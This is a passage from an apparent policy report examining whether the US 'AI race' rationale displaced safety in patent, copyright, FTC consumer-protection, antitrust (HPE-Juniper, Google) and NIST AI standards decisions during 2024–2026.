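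Safety was not a consideration in these decisions, so the goal of AI leadership could not have displaced it. The 2024 guidance mentioned harms from AI and the 2025 notice doesn't, but those harms never affected whether a chemist counted as an inventor. The concern about patents on inventions without enough human ingenuity did lose influence, but that is a concern about innovation.

Patents can still affect safety indirectly. In *Ex parte Mittal*, decided in November 2025, the Board reversed a finding that a method for retraining a model already in use was ineligible for a patent, according to ILN IP Insider's *The Recent Expansion of Patent Elegibility for AI Inventions Before the USPTO* (2025). The method detects and corrects data drift, which occurs when real-world data changes and the model becomes less reliable. A patent on such a method could encourage more research into reliability,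 or it could stop other developers from using the method. The Patent Act doesn't require the examiner to consider which is more likely.

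## How did the Copyright Office answer the argument that AI training must be free to beat China?

Patent officials cited American leadership while making AI techniques easier to protect, but AI developers have cited it to the US Copyright Office to argue for limiting the protection of other people's work. The developers train their models on enormous collections of books, articles, images and music, much of it under copyright. They argue that the United States could lose its lead in AI if they had to get permission to use all the copyrighted material.

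The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. Judges decide whether an AI company has infringed a copyright, and they are free to disagree with the Office. In August 2023 the Office asked the public about copyright and AI. It received more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries, according to its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

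Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, released the Office's findings on AI training on May 9, 2025. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) is a "pre-publication" version, which the Office released early because members of Congress and others had asked about it.

### Fair use and its four factors

A developer copies works when it assembles a training dataset, and often again during training. Copying without permission normally infringes copyright, so the developer needs a defense, and the main one is fair use. Judges created this defense, and Congress later wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. Courts must weigh four factors together, without a fixed formula, and the developer must prove that its use was fair.

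| Factor | What a court asks | How the Office applied it to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Does the use have a new purpose, and is it commercial? | Often favors the developer, but less so if the model's output competes with the originals |
| Nature of the work | Is the work creative or factual, and has its owner published it? | Copying novels or songs is harder to defend than copying factual works |
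| Amount used | How much did the developer copy, and did it need that much? | Developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them unless their purpose justifies it |
| Effect on the market | Does the use reduce the work's sales or value? | Can count heavily against the developer, through lost sales, lost license fees or a flood of competing works |

Courts call a use "transformative" if it adds something new, with a different purpose or character, instead of just replacing the original. Whether a use qualifies depends on what someone does with the copy. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait for a magazine, and the Supreme Court found that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, which counted against the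 foundation. Justice Gorsuch suggested that displaying the same portrait in a nonprofit museum might well be fair use.

Suppose two developers each copy the same 100,000 thrillers. One builds a free tool for linguists who study how slang changes, and the other sells a program that writes thrillers. The Office would probably consider the first developer's copying fair use, because the linguists' tool gives nobody a reason to stop buying thrillers. The second developer would have a much weaker defense, especially if it took the books from a pirate site when it could have licensed them. The Office expects many real cases to fall between these two.

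The Office thought the purpose of the use and its effect on the market would usually matter most. Its broad view of market harm includes "dilution", which would occur if machine-written thrillers flooded the market and took readers from human writers, even if none of the new books resembled a particular old one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes that this idea doesn't appear in the Copyright Act and that no controlling decision has clearly adopted it. Re:Create, a coalition that lobbies on copyright, objected that the idea conflicts with copyright's goal of encouraging new works, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The New York Times, which is suing Microsoft over AI, welcomed the Office's conclusions about harm to news publishers.

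A developer has a weaker claim to fair use if it could have bought a license, but it doesn't need a license if its copying is fair. Courts avoid this circular reasoning by counting lost license fees only in markets that already exist or are reasonably likely to develop. The Office found such markets for some kinds of work. Shutterstock, a stock photo company, earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its AI deals. Markets for social media posts or personal photographs may never develop, and in those cases the fourth fair use factor, market harm, could favor the developer.

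### Two arguments about national strength

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Office that copyright liability would stop or badly hamper AI development, and that the United States would very likely lose its position as global leader. Stability AI, which makes image generators, said fair use was partly responsible for the country's existing lead. The chip company Qualcomm warned that developers would have reason to move abroad if other countries allowed training on copyrighted works and US law remained uncertain.

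The passages that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes from these comments don't mention China. OpenAI made the comparison with China in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. The Office cited that submission in a footnote, so it had seen the argument before releasing its findings.

The comparison with China strengthens the developers' case. A US licensing requirement wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from copying American books in China, so it would burden developers in the United States but not their Chinese rivals. The size of that disadvantage depends on the price of licenses and whether developers can get them at all. The Office remarked that licensing may not be a developer's biggest cost, since computing power is also expensive.

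The availability of licenses is the harder problem. Anthropic said that nobody actively manages or licenses most copyrighted works, and Meta argued that it couldn't find and negotiate with the author of every internet review. If they are right, a strict licensing rule would effectively ban training on much of the web, however much developers were willing to pay.

Rights holders also made a competitiveness argument. Groups representing songwriters and composers predicted that unlicensed training would all but end professional music writing within a generation and harm the US trade balance. CCC, an organization that sells collective copyright licenses, cited a US Chamber of Commerce study that credits industries based on intellectual property with more than $5 trillion in economic activity and $140 billion in exports. Those figures also cover industries that rely on patents and trademarks,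 so they overstate the importance of books, music and film, and they don't show how much of that activity AI training would put at risk.

Some commenters denied that developers had to choose between paying creators and building good models. They cited systems such as Adobe's image generator, Firefly, trained only on licensed or public domain material. These examples are encouraging for images and music, but they don't show that anyone could train a leading language model this way.

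### Did leadership change the legal analysis?

The developers' argument fits best under the fourth factor, because some courts consider the public benefits of a use there. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether such benefits related to copyright's concern with producing new creative expression, and how they compared with the copyright owner's likely losses. National leadership is hard to connect to that concern, because the United States could get further ahead of China in AI without anyone producing new creative expression.

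The U.S. Copyright Office applied this standard strictly. It accepted that there were "strong claims to public benefits on both sides". The claimed benefits of unlicensed training that it discussed included greater human creativity, potentially life-saving services and less biased models, but not American leadership. It then concluded that unlicensed training offered no "copyright-related benefits that would change the fair use balance" beyond those it had already counted. Under this approach, even a very large benefit may not help a developer if it is unrelated to copyright's purpose.

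The Office reasoned similarly about competition between companies. Andreessen Horowitz and others had warned that only the richest developers could afford licenses, which would entrench their power. The Office took the concern seriously but considered it a matter for antitrust law and the agencies that enforce it. It also cited a warning by Pierre Leval, a judge and leading writer on fair use, against "false factors" that distract courts from copyright's goals. By the same logic, a developer worried about Chinese competition should take the problem to Congress or the White House.

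The Copyright Office mentioned competitiveness in its conclusion but did not base its legal analysis on it. The Office wrote that analysis and research, "the types of uses that are critical to international competitiveness", were unlikely to produce substitutes for the works used in training. These uses are likely to be fair because they don't replace the originals, and that reasoning doesn't depend on competitiveness.

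The Office's claim about which uses matter for competitiveness is also doubtful. A developer may train one general-purpose model and sell it to hospitals, programmers and thriller writers. If the thriller writing makes the training unlawful, the developer can't easily keep the medical part and discard the rest. The Office's conclusion doesn't explain why the strategically important uses would then be safe. A developer could reasonably reply that the Office assumed American competitiveness depends on the uses that are easiest to defend as fair use.

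### What the Office recommended

The Office advised Congress to let the licensing market develop without government intervention. It noted that voluntary deals were growing and that commenters showed little support for changing the statute. It also expected court decisions to help, because companies may be putting off deals until they learn whether they need licenses.

It considered three other options:

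- **Compulsory licensing** would let developers use works at rates set by law, whether or not the owners agreed. The Office rejected this option because fixed rates and terms could become hard to change and could prevent better arrangements from developing.
- **Extended collective licensing** would let an authorized organization license a whole category of works, while owners could still choose to license separately. The Office preferred this if the market clearly failed for a particular kind of work.
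- **An opt-out system** would allow training unless the owner objected. The Office considered this inconsistent with the basic principle that a developer needs the owner's consent.

Collective deals could also raise antitrust problems because competitors would be agreeing on terms. The Office asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on a possible exemption.

In its closing pages, the Office said that American leadership in AI "would best be furthered by supporting both" the technology and creative sectors. This is a competitiveness argument for licensing, and in making it the Office partly accepted the developers' premise that copyright policy should serve American leadership in AI. But the Office avoided the question OpenAI had raised. If licensing slows American developers more than it helps American authors, policymakers can't support both industries without deciding how much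 each should lose.

### The attempt to remove Perlmutter

President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025, the day before Perlmutter released the findings. On May 10, a White House personnel official emailed Perlmutter that her position was "terminated effective immediately". Trump named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche acting Librarian, and Blanche appointed another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, to replace Perlmutter.

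Perlmutter sued, arguing that only the Librarian can remove the Register and that Blanche wasn't lawfully the acting Librarian, according to *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction Preserving Register of Copyrights* (2026) by Munger, Tolles & Olson, the firm representing her. Trump had relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill certain posts in executive agencies without Senate approval, so the dispute is partly about whether the Library of Congress is an executive agency.

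A district court refused to protect Perlmutter's position during the lawsuit, but on September 10, 2025, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to bar Blanche, Perkins and other officials from interfering with her work while the case continued. Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government at the Supreme Court, reproduces the judges' opinions and presents the government's objections to the order in *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025).

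Judge Pan, writing for the majority, concluded that the Vacancies Act probably doesn't cover the Library and that the Register mainly works for Congress. She compared the removal to a president trying to fire a judge's law clerk. Sauer replied that the Register does executive work by writing regulations, deciding copyright registration applications and negotiating with foreign governments. He also warned that the dispute was causing confusion, because some litigants in other cases were already arguing that the Office's recent actions were void.

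In November 2025, the Supreme Court put off a decision while it considered two other cases on presidential removals, although Justice Thomas would have sided with the government, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025). On June 30, 2026, the day after it gave presidents more power over the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court declined to suspend the D.C. Circuit's order, so Perlmutter could stay in office for the time being. IPWatchdog quotes the Court's statement that this was "not a ruling on the merits", meaning the justices hadn't decided whether Trump had the power to remove her.

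Perlmutter's position as Register is still insecure. Reid (2026), a law scholar, thinks in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* that the FTC ruling weakens the argument that the Register exercises little executive power, though Perlmutter could still win on the narrower question of the Vacancies Act. Even then, the Senate could confirm a new Librarian who replaced her on the first day. The administration, which Reid thought had lost interest in the case, has since asked the D.C. Circuit again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

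The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would take the Copyright Office out of the Librarian's control and make the Register a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation, according to Techdirt's *copyright office* page. The change would settle who chooses the Register, but it would also make it easier for a president to pick one who shares his views on AI training.

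The Office had promised a final version of its findings "in the near future" and expected no major changes. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) noted that the Office had not published one by July 2025, and it still hadn't when Lowenstein Sandler discussed the Supreme Court's order about a year later. Lowenstein Sandler expects a final version to carry more weight with judges and Congress, so a delay helps developers somewhat, whatever its cause.

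### Did Trump remove her because of the report?

No one disputes the timing of the email. Perlmutter alleges that Trump removed her because he disagreed with the Office's conclusions, and she cites statements he made afterward. Judge Pan mostly described this as an allegation, but she also wrote that Perlmutter "can likely establish" that disapproval of her work for Congress motivated the removal. Two of the three judges joined that opinion, so it deserves some weight, but they were deciding only whether to protect her temporarily and made no final finding about why Trump acted.

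Trump dismissed Hayden before the Office released its findings, so he may have wanted new leadership throughout the Library for other reasons. Or the White House may have known what the Office was about to publish. The one-day gap between the release and the email is suspicious, but it doesn't rule out either explanation.

The courts may never settle the question. The government argues that a president can dismiss the Librarian at will and the Librarian can dismiss the Register at will, which would make Trump's reasons irrelevant. Perlmutter's main claim doesn't depend on those reasons either, because an official without the power to remove her can't do so for any reason.

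Even if Perlmutter proved that Trump removed her because of the report, that wouldn't show he was thinking about China. He might have objected to the cost for American companies, or to an official giving Congress advice he opposed. Nor would this be a clear case of the race argument displacing safety, since the Office was protecting authors' incomes and control over their work rather than people from dangerous or deceptive AI. Her removal is relevant to safety mainly because other officials may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings about AI if they believe she lost her job for doing so.

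### The White House and the courts

The AI Action Plan made no recommendation on copyright, but Trump gave his own view in a speech on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the plan. He said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every book and article their models learned from, and that China wasn't doing so. The speech shows that he accepted the developers' argument about competition, but it is weaker evidence of why he had tried to remove Perlmutter ten weeks earlier.

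The White House was more cautious in its legislative recommendations to Congress in March 2026. It said it believed that training on copyrighted material doesn't break the law, but it acknowledged opposing views and wanted the courts to decide. It also suggested that Congress consider ways for rights holders to negotiate collectively with AI companies. These recommendations were close to the Office's advice, which also favored waiting for the courts and saw a possible role for collective licensing, although the two disagreed about how much training the law already allows.

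The courts have so far paid little attention to national competition. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against AI companies that had trained models on books without permission, and neither based the decision on competition with China. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but considered Anthropic's central library of pirated copies separately and did not excuse it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

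The *Kadrey* judge considered a similar argument from Meta, which suggested that the public would suffer if developers had to pay for training data. He rejected the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them badly enough. This is a convincing reason to think AI development would continue, but it doesn't address whether a Chinese rival that pays nothing would gain an advantage. He also took the Office's concern about market dilution seriously, whereas the *Bartz* judge did not accept it.

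These are two early rulings by trial judges, and Lowenstein Sandler describes the decisions so far as narrow and dependent on their facts. In October 2026 the parties in a large group of cases against OpenAI in New York were still disputing fair use. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief there with headings on transformative use, licensing markets, piracy and precedents. None of the headings mentions China or American leadership, which suggests that the group didn't think it needed to answer the national competition argument at length.

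## How have the competition authorities used the AI race as a reason?

When AI developers warned that only the richest companies could afford copyright licenses, the Copyright Office left the problem to the agencies that enforce antitrust law. The main antitrust agencies are the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC. The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, and it most clearly used the AI race as a reason in a case under that law about fake product reviews.

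### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr's subscribers get more than 40 AI writing tools, for uses including emails and song lyrics. One of them generated product reviews. A user entered a product name or keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced up to three drafts. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited drafts.

In September 2024 the FTC, which then had a Democratic majority, accused Rytr of breaking the law by selling this tool. In a complaint quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the FTC objected that the tool added specific details with "no relation to the user's input". It also alleged that the tool's only likely use was to help people post fake reviews. The complaint counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, according to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024).

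The FTC's main theory was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its products as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers didn't, and the Court held the company responsible for giving the shops the means to commit fraud. The FTC also alleged that the tool was unfair because it was likely to harm consumers and had no legitimate benefits.

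Rytr had already stopped offering the tool when it settled. In December 2024 the FTC issued a consent order, a binding settlement, that banned the company for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, both Republicans, voted against the order.

Consumer Reports (2024), a product-testing nonprofit, had told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators face too few consequences, including platforms that "tolerate or even facilitate abuse". Industry lawyers thought the FTC had gone too far. The law firm Kelley Drye titled its piece *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. Paul Lekas, writing for the software trade group SIIA, thought this was the first time the FTC had used the means and instrumentalities theory against a product with both honest and dishonest uses.

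### From no violation to an undue burden

The AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's past orders, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and of its investigations begun under Biden. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number of orders under review at more than a dozen. The FTC set aside the Rytr order by a 2–0 vote on December 22, 2025. By then Ferguson was chairman, Holyoak had left and Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners, so no one was left to dissent.

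The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. It relied only on the public interest, and the FTC reasoned in four steps:

1. The complaint didn't describe a violation of the FTC Act.
2. An order that corrects no violation does nothing for consumers.
3. The order therefore places an undue burden on AI innovation.
4. Keeping it would be contrary to the public interest.

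Most of the document defends the first step. The FTC listed three situations in which the means and instrumentalities theory had applied before. In the first, a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr had created any. In the second, the product is deceptive by nature, like a false label, but an honest customer could use Rytr's tool to write a first draft. In the third, the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive people. The complaint came closest to this with its figures on heavy users, but it never alleged that Rytr knew what they did with their drafts.

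The FTC rejected the unfairness theory for similar reasons. The complaint didn't identify any published reviews, so it hadn't shown that consumers were likely to be hurt. It also didn't account for the benefit of helping people write honest reviews.

The FTC gave the third step much less attention. It cited no lost sales at Rytr, no other developer that had abandoned a product and no Chinese company that had gained from the order. It didn't need such evidence because it had already decided that the order had no benefit, so almost any burden on the company would be undue.

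The decision therefore depends on whether the 2024 complaint was really so weak. Its biggest defect was that it cited no published fake review, though investigators could presumably have looked for one. The FTC also repeated Ferguson's argument that its old theory would also apply to anyone who makes pencils or typewriters. This comparison is unconvincing because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product, and its maker can't see that a customer has written 10,000 reviews. Rytr's records arguably gave it reason to ask questions. A commission worried about both fake reviews and innovation could have replaced the ban with a limit on volume or a duty to investigate unusually heavy users.

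### Was the race a ground for the decision?

The FTC opened its order with the race for AI dominance, but its legal argument doesn't depend on that race. Innovation plays a small part in the argument. Under its precedents, the FTC had to weigh the need to change an order against the need to keep it, and it counted the burden on innovation as a reason for change. It could have made the same point about a needless ban on a company in any industry.

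The strongest evidence for this is that Ferguson had already made the same legal case four months before EO 14179. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that Rytr's tool had lawful uses, that the FTC had to show the company knew about the unlawful ones, and that the action risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The FTC quoted that phrase when it set aside the Rytr order. Holyoak made the argument about unfairness, also four months before EO 14179.

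Ferguson's dissent did appeal to national strength. He credited America's commercial power partly to its tolerance of new industries and wanted AI companies to have room to develop. But he didn't mention China or a race. He also argued that the case threatened free speech, because Rytr's product helps people write. The 2025 order leaves out the free speech argument and adds one about the AI race.

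Ferguson would probably have voted to set the order aside even without talk of an AI race, but the question might never have come before him. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it. Rytr had not filed a petition. The Action Plan is therefore the most likely reason the FTC returned to a closed case against a small company that had accepted its punishment.

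The FTC went further in its press release, which said the Rytr order burdened innovation "in violation of" Trump's executive order and the Action Plan. But the FTC had issued the order before either document existed, and neither can change the FTC Act. The reversal also has a more general explanation. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, which suggests the new leadership was ready to undo its predecessors' work in many fields.

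The FTC must weigh the harm of fake reviews, it removed a protection against them, and the record ties that change to AI dominance. On these points, the race argument meets the test for displacing a safety consideration. But the test also asks, as its fourth question, whether the result would have been the same without the argument, and commissioners with these legal views would probably have reached the same result if they had reopened the case at all.

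The loss to consumers was also limited, because posting a fake review is still illegal. On the day the FTC released Rytr from the ban, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. However, policing one toolmaker is easier than policing thousands of anonymous reviewers, and the FTC gave up some of its power to police toolmakers.

### The FTC's other AI cases

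Lawyers expected more reversals after Rytr. Eight months later, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) surveyed the FTC's work on AI and discussed no other order that the agency had set aside. If Rytr was the only reversal among more than a dozen orders, the FTC's review was selective. But the Action Plan also covered investigations, which the FTC usually conducts in private. A company would have little reason to announce that its investigation was over, so the public can't tell how many ended this way.

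Meanwhile, the FTC kept suing companies that made false claims about AI. On the same day that Ferguson opposed the case against Rytr, he had supported the one against DoNotPay, which deceived customers about what its AI legal service could do. In the set-aside order, the FTC cited DoNotPay as the kind of case it would continue to bring.

The FTC has brought several deception cases involving AI since Trump returned to office. Workado claimed its detector for AI-written text was suitable for general use, but had trained it mainly on academic writing. The FTC prohibited the company from making unsupported claims. Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn with its products, and its proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment. In another case, a media conglomerate and two smaller companies sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target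 advertisements based on conversations near people's phones. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone, and the companies were reselling email lists bought from data brokers.

DiResta calls this a "dual approach", in which the FTC pursues lies about what AI can do but has cut back on cases about what AI does. This leaves a gap in consumer protection, because a company that exaggerates the abilities of a weak product faces more legal risk than one that accurately advertises a product suited to fraud. Still, the FTC exists to prevent harms like people losing their savings to false promises about AI income, and it has continued to help those victims despite the AI race.

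The FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, after parents sued AI companies over their children's suicides. It asked companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI how they make money from users' attention and what they disclose about collecting data. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) quotes Ferguson as wanting to consider the effects on children while ensuring that the United States "maintains its role as a global leader". The inquiry only demands information, but the FTC invoked US leadership while increasing its scrutiny of the country's most important AI companies.

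An order meant to promote AI leadership later led the FTC to propose a policy that would create legal risks for AI developers. In December 2025, Trump's order against state AI laws directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies when developers alter a model's output to comply with those laws, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy". The agency said that consumers expect truthful answers, and that a developer may deceive them by steering a model toward goals other than truthfulness without clearly saying so.

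The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* criticizes the FTC for treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. If the FTC adopted the statement, a company could face a deception claim for a safeguard against discrimination. That would be hard to explain as a way of beating China, because it would create a new legal risk for American developers. The administration's opposition to what it sees as ideological bias is a better explanation, as it is for OMB's removal of discrimination tests.

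### HPE, Juniper and Huawei

The most important antitrust example is the merger of two networking equipment makers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks. HPE agreed to buy Juniper for $14 billion in January 2024. They were the second- and third-largest suppliers of wireless networks to large organizations in the United States, and together with the market leader, Cisco, controlled over 70 percent of that market. Juniper had grown quickly by using AI to find and fix network faults. The companies promised that the merger would produce a network "built with AI and for AI", according to RCR Wireless' *HPE, Juniper merger wins DoJ approval* (2025).

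The Justice Department, under Trump, sued in January 2025 to block HPE's acquisition of Juniper but settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business with about 0.1 percent of the market, and to license some of Juniper's AI software to a competitor.

A month later, the Justice Department dismissed Roger Alford and William Rinner, two senior antitrust officials who had opposed the settlement, accusing them of insubordination. Two days after that, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that intelligence officials had persuaded the department to allow the merger to help American companies compete with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. An unnamed security official said blocking the merger would have "hindered American companies and empowered" their Chinese competitors.

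Officials did not invent the national security argument after the dismissals, though its timing looks suspicious because the department needed a better explanation for the settlement than lobbying. HPE had cited national security in a court filing on July 7, as Fortune (2025) pointed out in response to claims that it had never come up. Fortune explains the argument that a combined HPE and Juniper would have a larger market share in places where the alternative might be Huawei. In August, a Justice Department spokesperson told the press that the intelligence community had raised such concerns "directly to Department leadership", according to MLex's *HPE-Juniper resolution based on merits, considered national security concerns, US DOJ says* (2025).

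Much more came out because of the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case to oppose the settlement and obtained documents and testimony. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), HPE had hired three well-connected advisers to win over the administration. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, went with an HPE executive to see the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official in May 2025.

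At a meeting in June, Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, disagreed that creating "national champions", large companies meant to compete abroad on the country's behalf, would improve national security. HPE complained that the division wasn't taking the deal's security benefits seriously and appealed to the Justice Department's senior leaders, who agreed to a settlement within weeks. Slater left her post in February 2026.

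It is hard to separate the Huawei argument from the lobbying, because HPE's lobbyists helped bring the argument to the intelligence agencies. Agency officials may have sincerely agreed with it, and they may have raised the concern without HPE's help. The official explanation of the settlement doesn't resolve the question, because HPE sent the Justice Department a draft of that explanation. According to Rinner, the department made only one significant change to the draft.

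Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement on August 12, 2026, without relying on national security. He reasoned that the government might lose at trial, partly because the merged company would have about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal. He also reasoned that if he rejected the settlement, the Justice Department could drop the case and leave the public with no conditions. Although he had "little doubt" that the merger might reduce competition, he thought the conditions might help competition a little.

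Pitts also found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with national security officials, but he didn't reject the settlement over this, because the states had since uncovered the contacts. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the settlement as "approved under duress". Legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act still has any force, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). The states can still bring their own lawsuit against the merger.

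The Huawei argument would have been much harder to defend at trial. The lawsuit concerned buyers in the United States, such as businesses and government offices, who might pay more after the merger, while the benefit would come mainly in foreign markets. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that helping competition in one market does not justify a merger that harms it in another. But prosecutors have wide discretion to settle, so a competitiveness argument that would fail in court can still end a case if senior officials accept it.

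The merger is therefore good evidence that competition with China can influence antitrust decisions, although lobbying may have mattered more. It is not evidence that the race displaces safety, because the Antitrust Division was trying to protect customers from higher prices and slower innovation, not from dangerous AI. The closest thing to a safety objection was a warning from the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, that the merger would concentrate the supply of network technology in fewer hands.

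### Google and the AI partnerships

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. Google replied that such remedies would damage American technological leadership. The department dropped its demand about the AI stakes in March 2025 but continued to seek the sale of Chrome after Trump had made AI dominance federal policy.

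Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025, but he prohibited Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI model, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. AI affected his decision mainly because chatbots had become serious rivals to search engines, which made him cautious about drastic remedies. This reasoning concerns companies competing for users, and it would apply even if no foreign country were developing AI.

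The FTC's staff took a similar view of competition in a report in January 2025, days before Biden left office. They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the AI companies to change cloud providers. The deals could also, they noted, give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical information. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they treated the size of the largest technology companies as a possible threat to AI innovation.

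### Do large national companies win races?

Supporters of national champions argue that a company with more customers can spread the cost of research, or of training a large AI model, over more sales, and can survive a price war with a government-backed foreign rival. RCR Wireless asked why the Justice Department would oppose a merger that could strengthen America's position when both recent administrations had subsidized domestic technology for that purpose. Britain's competition authority has faced similar pressure to support growth.

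Supporters can also cite the history of AT&T, which once ran most of the American telephone system. In 1981 the Defense Department urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against the company because the military depended on a unified network. The Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T agreed in 1982 to break itself up. Long-distance calls became cheaper and new companies entered the market. But AT&T's equipment business later declined, and the United States now has no large maker of mobile network equipment to match Huawei. How much the breakup contributed to that decline is disputed, since the company also made costly mistakes during the dot-com boom.

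The opposing view is that competition at home makes companies strong enough to win abroad. The economist Michael Porter made the best-known case for this in 1990, after studying successful industries in ten countries. He found that these industries often had several fierce domestic rivals, as Japan's car and camera industries did. A protected champion has less reason to improve, and if it chooses the wrong technology, the country has no other company to rely on.

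HPE's own files support this view. Juniper's share of the North American market rose from 1.7 percent in 2019 to 10.7 percent in 2024, after Juniper bought the startup Mist Systems and built on its AI tools. HPE's chief executive called Mist the "biggest threat" to HPE's wireless business. HPE responded with Project Gravity, a multiyear effort to improve its own AI, and Beat Mist, a program that trained its staff to compete with Juniper. Competition from an American rival had pushed HPE to build better AI, and the merger removed that pressure.

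## What happened to safety work at the federal AI standards center?

The patent, copyright and merger decisions involved little safety work that the race argument could displace. A small testing center at NIST, the federal standards institute, is a better place to look for such displacement because its original purpose was safety. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the "super intelligence" order of September 2026.

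### Why voluntary standards matter

NIST keeps official time, supplies reference materials for checking laboratory instruments and writes guidance on cybersecurity. Its methods for AI are voluntary, but companies and governments need an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

Small choices in a test can change the result. When the center tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A company that can choose its own method can report whichever result it prefers. In a safety test, it could try a few weak attacks and announce that its model had resisted them. NIST has also published guidance on the statistics of AI testing, which Executive Gov says distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions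 from its estimated accuracy on a broader range of similar ones.

Government purchasing can give voluntary methods force. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration for the center to support the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it submits to private standards bodies. A NIST report on AI standards lists the goals of such standards as promoting innovation and competition, minimizing harm and promoting public trust. An administration can therefore shift the emphasis from one goal to another without making a rule.

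### Three names and two missions

AISI's early announcements put safety first. In November 2023, NIST founded a consortium of outside organizations to work with the institute. NIST planned research on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems" in its Federal Register (2023) notice. In the summary, reposted as *Federal Register Notice*, NIST promised to promote "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI".

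A year later, AISI started a task force with other agencies to test models for risks to national security and public safety. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described maintaining American leadership in AI as a government "imperative". That was two months before EO 14179, so the center was already using the competitiveness argument while it still had "safety" in its name.

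Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute's guidance was voluntary.

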